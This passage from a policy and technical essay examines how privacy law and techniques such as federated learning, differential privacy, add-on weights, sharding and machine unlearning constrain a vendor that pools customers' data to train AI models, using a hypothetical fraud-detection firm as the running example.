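Both sides may overestimate the change. Companies already use legitimate interest as a basis for AI training, and in May 2025 a German court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from relying on it to train on its users' public posts. A new article would make such decisions more predictable and objections harder to win. It would help companies like Meta, which hold data as controllers, much more than vendors that hold it as processors for business customers. As reported, the change concerns the legal ground for training and would not release a processor from its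 customers' instructions. A business could still hold its vendor to an isolation limit, but the people in its records would lose some power to enforce a purpose limit.

### American state laws

About 20 American states have general privacy laws, and many follow Virginia's. Virginia's law says its duties do not restrict a company's ability to use data for internal research to develop or improve its products, which gives companies broad permission without requiring a customer's signature. Maryland's law is stricter, and since April 2026 it has required companies to collect only what is reasonably necessary for a product or service the consumer has asked for. A vendor that serves both states will probably either follow the stricter rule everywhere or keep two versions of its data pool.

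### The argument over data minimisation

Data minimisation is the principle that a company should collect and keep only the data it needs for a stated purpose. Critics argue that it prevents useful AI, because nobody can know in advance what data will be useful for. For example, a hospital could use years-old scans to train a model that finds tumours, but it collected them to treat patients, some of whom have since moved away or died.

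*Data Regulation and Policy Implications of AI Adoption* (Pisani and Cennamo, 2026) finds that strict purpose limits and inconsistent consent rules leave European companies unsure when they can reuse data, most of all in health care and finance. Google Denmark paid for the research, though Pisani and Cennamo say they worked independently. They want clearer rules on training, and trusted intermediaries to manage access, but don't ask for weaker safeguards. Their evidence is stronger on companies' uncertainty than on how many useful products Europe has lost.

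In Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Voracious Appetite for Data Imperils Key Privacy Principles* (2025), the American privacy lawyer D. Reed Freeman Jr. objects to state rules that let companies use data only for the purpose for which the consumer gave it. Under such a rule, he says, "You can't train." He would rather regulate specific harms, such as unfair hiring or lending decisions.

Defenders of data limits reply that AI developers need less data than they think. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told Bloomberg Government that a huge unsorted dataset teaches a model bad grammar, conspiracy theories and errors. The London lawyer Eduardo Ustaran argues that developers can satisfy data minimisation by showing that the data they use is necessary, and points to DeepSeek's success with less data. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness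 and Security* argues that people and businesses invest and trade more readily in a market whose protections they can depend on.

These replies address the quantity of data, but Freeman objects to the purpose it is used for. If Marlow halved its records, each shop would see about eight more mistakes a year, so a rule making Marlow justify every record would do little harm. A purpose limit that rules out the shared model would add 180 mistakes a year at each shop. The defenders are right that minimisation need not do much harm, but their argument doesn't justify a purpose limit as narrow as "screening this shop's payments".

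A wider purpose can avoid most of that drawback. "Detecting fraud at all subscribing shops" permits the shared model and still forbids the list for advertisers. This works for a vendor whose product has a specific use. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot do the same, because it wants the model to be good at everything, and any purpose broad enough to cover that would hardly limit how it uses the data.

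Freeman's alternative of regulating harms also has a weakness, because it means waiting for someone to suffer a harm and trace it to a model, perhaps years after training.

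## Technical ways to learn across customers within the limits

Engineers can sometimes reduce the drawbacks of a data limit by changing what a vendor collects, how it trains models, or what it can remove from a model afterwards. Most of these methods help with an isolation limit that bans disclosing one customer's data to another, but few help with one that bans using that data to benefit other customers. The argument over data minimisation mostly treats the drawbacks of a limit as fixed.

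### Separate weights for each customer

Marlow could train a separate model for each shop, so the bookshop's payments would train a model that only the bookshop uses. This satisfies both kinds of isolation limit, and Marlow can erase everything it learned from the bookshop by deleting one file. But it gives up the whole gain from pooling the shops' data.

Add-on weights are a compromise. Marlow trains a base model on data it is allowed to use for everyone, freezes its parameters, and trains a small, separate set of extra parameters for each shop on that shop's own records. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common version. The extra parameters take up little space, so Marlow can store every shop's set and load the right one when a payment arrives.

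Suppose 25 shops agree to let their records be used to train the base model, which has an error of 2.4%. A shop that refuses can still adapt that model to its own shoppers. It gets most of the benefit of the pooled records without contributing any, unless Marlow imposes a reciprocity rule.

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to combine the add-ons. Each data owner trains an extra module on its own data, alongside a frozen copy of the same public language model. The owner shares the module but not the data. The combined model uses the most relevant modules for each piece of text.

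The researchers simulated data owners with collections of mathematics, code and educational text. The public model alone averaged 36.9 across a range of tests, and the combined model averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together scored 51.5 with twice as much computing and 46.3 with equal computing. So the modules kept about three-quarters of the largest gain from pooling the data.

An owner can also leave by having its module removed. When the researchers removed a module trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. A module can still leak its training data. When the researchers gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and tried to make it complete them, it reproduced 0.7% of them nearly word for word, compared with 0.1% for a model not trained on the collection.

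FlexOlmo suits a few large owners with different kinds of data better than it suits Marlow. Each simulated owner trained its module on 50 billion tokens, and a shop with 10,000 payments has far too little data to train a useful one. The method also breaks a ban on using one customer's data to benefit others, because every user gains from every module.

### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model while each customer keeps its own records. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) describes the usual cycle. Each organisation downloads the shared model, trains it on its own data, and sends back the changed parameters. A central server combines them into a new shared model, and the cycle repeats.

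Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50. The bookshop, with 10,000 records, moves it to 0.56, and a shoe chain with 30,000 records moves it to 0.52. The server averages the two values, weighted by number of records, and gets 0.53. Training a real model repeats this for thousands or billions of parameters over many rounds.

Participants in federated learning usually do much better than they would alone. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Framework for Distributed Chemical Process Optimization* (2026), three chemical plants cut their prediction errors by about 63%, 78% and 50% compared with models trained only on their own data. *Collaborative System Failure Prognostics via Federated Longitudinal-Survival Modeling* (2026) divided engine records among ten participants. The worst-placed participant working alone had a typical error of 37 cycles in predicting how long an engine would last,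 compared with 18 for the federated model.

The comparison with ordinary pooling is less consistent. Federated training beat pooled training on one of the engine datasets and clearly lost on two others. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) compared the two on five small datasets, with the records split among five participants, and federated training was less accurate by 0.9 to 10.3 percentage points. On German Credit, which sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks, accuracy was 74.9% with federated training and 78.0% with pooling. The gap was wider on a measure that counts rare outcomes as heavily as common ones, which is discouraging for fraud detection, where the outcome that matters is rare.

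These were experiments, and few large deployments exist. Kuo and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had worked on federated projects between organisations, mostly in health care and finance. The interviewees described mostly organisational obstacles: contracts, cost, incompatible data formats, and members who worried that smaller contributors would gain more than they gave. A researcher on a fraud detection project blamed its failure on a lack of interest from the business side. The team had to use fraud rates from published interviews for a prototype because its partner company wouldn't supply its own.

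Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about relied on contracts and one trusted coordinator, and some interviewees thought stronger privacy techniques were unnecessary for their purposes. Marlow would be the natural coordinator for its shops. But Marlow already receives their payments to screen them, so federated learning would protect the shops only if the screening software ran on their own computers. Otherwise Marlow would still hold all 100 shops' records, kept separate only by its promise not to combine them.

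Federated learning can help a company comply with a ban on disclosing customer data, but not with a ban on benefiting from it. It also doesn't remove a record's effect on the model. Shi and colleagues write that it has rarely been used to train language models because synchronizing the participants takes a lot of resources and the resulting models are worse. They also note that the exchanged updates can still leak private information. King and Saade advise policymakers to treat it as an extra layer of protection that isn't enough by itself.

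### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anybody can learn about one record from a model. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, give the standard definition. A training method A satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. The privacy budget is ε (epsilon), and a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

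Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain shopper's payment is in Marlow's training data. The table shows how sure the attacker could become after studying the model, if we ignore δ.

| ε | Largest change in probability, e^ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |
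| 16 | 8.9 million times | almost 100% |

These are worst cases, and real attackers usually learn much less. Still, a vendor that advertises differential privacy with an ε of 16 guarantees very little.

Differentially private training calculates how each record would change the model's parameters, caps the size of that change, adds up the changes from a large batch, and mixes in random noise. The noise needed to hide one record doesn't grow with the number of records, so it distorts the result less when the pool is larger. A vendor with a million records can therefore offer the same privacy guarantee with less loss of accuracy than one with 10,000, which gives vendors another reason to pool customers' data.

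Training a language model with differential privacy can substantially reduce its accuracy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the start, with an ε of at most 2. Google needed batches of about 518,000 text sequences to keep the noise added for privacy manageable. VaultGemma answered 52% of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 71% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a test of general knowledge it scored 11%, compared with 40%. Its results resemble those of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and Google puts the gap at roughly five years of progress. Some of the gap comes from Gemma 3's newer design and training, so the noise may account for less than the full difference in scores.

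Google tested about a million samples of the training text and couldn't get VaultGemma to reproduce any of them, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. Its privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee treats repeated copies of a document as separate records, and some documents could appear up to seven times, so it gives less protection to people mentioned in many places.

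Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied what a model loses when it trains with differential privacy. They took a model whose training data ended in 2020, trained it further on newer Wikipedia articles, and had it write articles on the same subjects. A program then checked each claim against the original article. For articles about AI, 32.9% of claims were correct before the extra training, 37.7% after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with an ε of 16, and 31.6% with an ε of 8, so privacy removed most or all of the gain. The difference at 16 was small enough to be chance, but human checkers found more errors in the private model's articles.

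They also found that a private model learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the data. This is a problem for Marlow, whose pool is most useful against rare scams. In training, a scam that has struck two shops once each is hard to tell apart from two shoppers' private habits. Marlow's model would learn the patterns that forty shops share but miss many of the rare ones.

### Hiding a shopper and hiding a shop

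Most differential privacy guarantees protect one record at a time, but a customer may contribute thousands. Chua and colleagues give a simple rule that a method with a privacy budget of ε for one record has a budget of kε for a person with k records. In the Enron emails they studied, half the senders had written at most two emails, and one had written 5,049. If ε is 1 for each email, it is at most 2 for half the senders but 5,049 for the most prolific one, which is effectively no protection. Tighter calculations exist for the usual training method, but they don't remove the problem.

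A vendor can instead protect all the data from one person or one customer. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) uses the second version, in which the model must come out nearly the same if one participant's entire dataset changes. The bookshop would want this version because it wants to hide its pattern of trade, which no single payment reveals.

Suppose Marlow wants to publish the number of fraudulent payments among its million records, and the true number is 5,000. Adding or removing one payment changes the count by at most one, so with an ε of 1, noise of about 1 is enough to hide that payment. Adding or removing a shop could change the count by up to 10,000, and noise of that size would make the figure useless. If Marlow counts at most 100 frauds from any shop, the noise falls to about 100, or 2% of the total. But a shop with 300 frauds then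 counts as if it had 100, so Marlow learns less from the shops with the most fraud.

Capping how many records each person contributes is a standard privacy step. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues, 2025) addresses records that belong to several people, such as an email between colleagues. Its method uses a record only if every owner is still under the cap, so one person who has reached the cap can keep emails they share with others out of the training data.

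Chua and colleagues measured how much privacy protection worsened a small language model's predictions, using at most ten emails from each sender. They used perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. Perplexity was 19.5 without privacy protection. Protecting each sender raised it to 28.5 with an ε of 8 and to 35.2 with an ε of 1. Protecting whole books in a collection of summaries raised it only from 25.6 to 27.3, so the loss in quality depends heavily on the data.

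Hiding a whole shop comes closest to meeting an isolation limit, but it doesn't satisfy a ban on benefit because the other shops still benefit from whatever the 100 have in common.

### Retraining only part of a model

Differential privacy doesn't satisfy a deletion requirement that extends to trained models. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that differential privacy keeps each record's influence on the model small, while deletion requires that no influence remain. Setting ε to zero would meet that requirement, but the model could then learn nothing from the data.

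"Machine Unlearning" proposes a way to reduce the computation needed for exact deletion. The vendor divides its records into separate groups, called shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' votes to make each prediction. When someone asks for deletion, the vendor removes the record and retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

Suppose Marlow splits its million records into 20 shards of 50,000. To handle one request, it retrains on 50,000 records instead of a million. The saving shrinks if Marlow handles several requests together, because they land in different shards.

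| Requests handled together | Shards to retrain, on average | Records to process | Saving over full retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50,000 | 20 times |
| 10 | 8 | 401,000 | 2.5 times |
| 60 | 19 | 954,000 | Almost none |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding stops helping at about three requests per shard. They saved more time by adding each shard's data to training in slices and saving a copy of the model before each slice, so retraining could start from the last copy made before the deleted record was added. A vendor can also put the people most likely to ask for deletion, such as those in countries with strong privacy laws, in the same shards.

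In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, this made deletion 4.63 times faster for a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times faster for pictures of house numbers, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, deletion was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by more than 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points.

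By Marlow's formula, a model trained on one shard has an error of 2.89%, compared with 2.20% for the full pool, and voting recovers only part of the difference. Sharding may be unnecessary for a fraud model. If Marlow can retrain the whole model overnight, it could do so once a month, leaving out the records that people have asked it to delete. Sharding matters more for models that take weeks and millions of pounds to train.

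### Unlearning that may not last

For those larger models, the alternative is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. One common method reverses training on the unwanted text so that the model gets worse at predicting it, and trains normally on other text to preserve the model's other abilities.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, tested whether six unlearning methods really removed data from a language model, using scientific abstracts and computer code as the data to forget. Under one method, the model's accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. Brief retraining on the same text brought accuracy back to about 77%. Some of this recovery may be ordinary relearning. But training on other text also restored some of the lost ability, more slowly, which suggests that much of it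 was still there.

After many rounds of unlearning, some models also lost their general abilities, and in some cases further training could not restore them. A vendor that receives deletion requests every week would run into this problem sooner than one that receives a single large request.

*SoK* (2025), a review of the field, also concludes that the common reverse-training methods hide knowledge more than they erase it. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Its method made a model forget facts about five topics. The researchers then retrained the model on two of them to see whether knowledge of the other three would return. After 1,000 steps, the model answered only 9 of 60 questions about those three correctly. This is one method tested on a small set of facts, and the result doesn't establish that the parameters hold no trace of the three topics.

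A vendor also has to convince the person who requested deletion that it happened. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) compared eleven methods on four requirements: making the model forget the data, keeping its other abilities, hiding from outsiders what it has forgotten, and giving the vendor evidence that the deletion happened. No method met all four, and ten of the eleven failed to keep enough of the model's other abilities.

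Their own remedy improved the scores, but it requires the vendor to keep running the original model, which learned from the deleted data. That model drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts that are much less likely under the adjusted model. Users see only the drafts that pass, but a deletion limit that covers models would forbid keeping the original. King and Saade see the same flaw in filters that block certain outputs, since the developer has to keep the information it wants to block. A regulator that can order a company to delete a model has little reason to accept either method as a substitute for deletion.

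### Purposes and shared lists

None of these methods limits what the vendor can use the model for. They control who sees the records, how much each record affects the model and whether the vendor can remove it later. Marlow could train a fraud model by federated learning, with strong differential privacy and prompt deletion, and then use the model to tell advertisers which shoppers buy expensive shoes. Only a contract or law, with someone checking compliance, would prevent this. FlexOlmo comes closest, because a vendor can switch off a module for uses the module's owner hasn't allowed, but the vendor still decides when to do so.

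A lookup pool has a more basic problem, because its product is the record itself. When Facewatch adds a suspect to its list, the next shop the suspect enters has to get an alert. Differential privacy would prevent this, because it requires the result to stay nearly the same whether or not any one person is on the list. Noise in a licence plate record would send police after the wrong car. Federated learning doesn't help because there is no model to send round, and a clean room that counts matches can't identify the person who has just walked into a shop. A lookup pool can hold fewer records, keep them for less time or share them with fewer customers, but each of these reduces coverage.

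### Which method meets which limit

The table applies to learning pools and splits the isolation limit into its two forms.

| Method | Deletion | Ban on disclosure | Ban on benefit | Purpose limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per customer | Yes, by deleting or retraining that model | Yes | Yes | No | The whole gain from pooling |
| Add-on weights over a base that everyone may use | Yes, for the add-on | Yes | Yes | No | Whatever the other customers' restricted data would have added |
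| Combined modules (FlexOlmo) | Yes, for a whole owner | Mostly | No | Partly, if the vendor uses the switch | 47.8 against 51.5 for full pooling |
| Federated learning | Records only | Partly | No | No | 1 to 10 points of accuracy on five small datasets |
| Differential privacy | No, though each record's effect is small | Yes, as far as ε allows | No | No | Roughly five years of progress for VaultGemma |
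| Sharded training | Yes | No | No | No | Under 2 points on easy tasks, up to 19 on a hard one |
| Approximate unlearning | Unproven | No | No | No | Often some of the model's other abilities |

A vendor such as Marlow could combine these methods. It could use federated learning with differential privacy to limit disclosure, and split its training data into shards to make deletion easier, but the accuracy losses would add up.

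Cheaper versions of these methods would make some limits easier to accept. If Marlow can remove a shopper's data from its model overnight, it has little reason to resist a deletion request. If the shops care only that no rival sees their files, federated learning meets that concern and lets Marlow keep most of the gain from learning across shops.

A ban on benefit would hurt Marlow as much as before, because federated learning, differential privacy and sharding all exist to preserve a shared model. A vendor that has paid for them would probably push for contracts that define isolation only as secrecy, and would have a better argument for an improvement licence than it had when its staff could read the files. Ribera Martínez's proposal that regulators accept privacy techniques in place of bans on combining data would move the law in the same direction. Since differential privacy works better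 with more records, the vendor would also have more reason to recruit contributors. With these methods, the vendor's incentive mostly shifts from holding the records to training on them.

Better base models could reduce the incentive to learn across customers. Suppose Marlow buys a base model trained on public data, adds a small set of weights for each shop, and gets an error of 2.3% without using one shop's records to serve another. With full isolation, each shop would then have ten extra mistakes a year instead of 180, and the total cost across 100 shops would fall from £360,000 to £20,000. But Marlow's rivals could buy the same base model, and a vendor competing with them might still want to use its customers' records to avoid those last ten mistakes.
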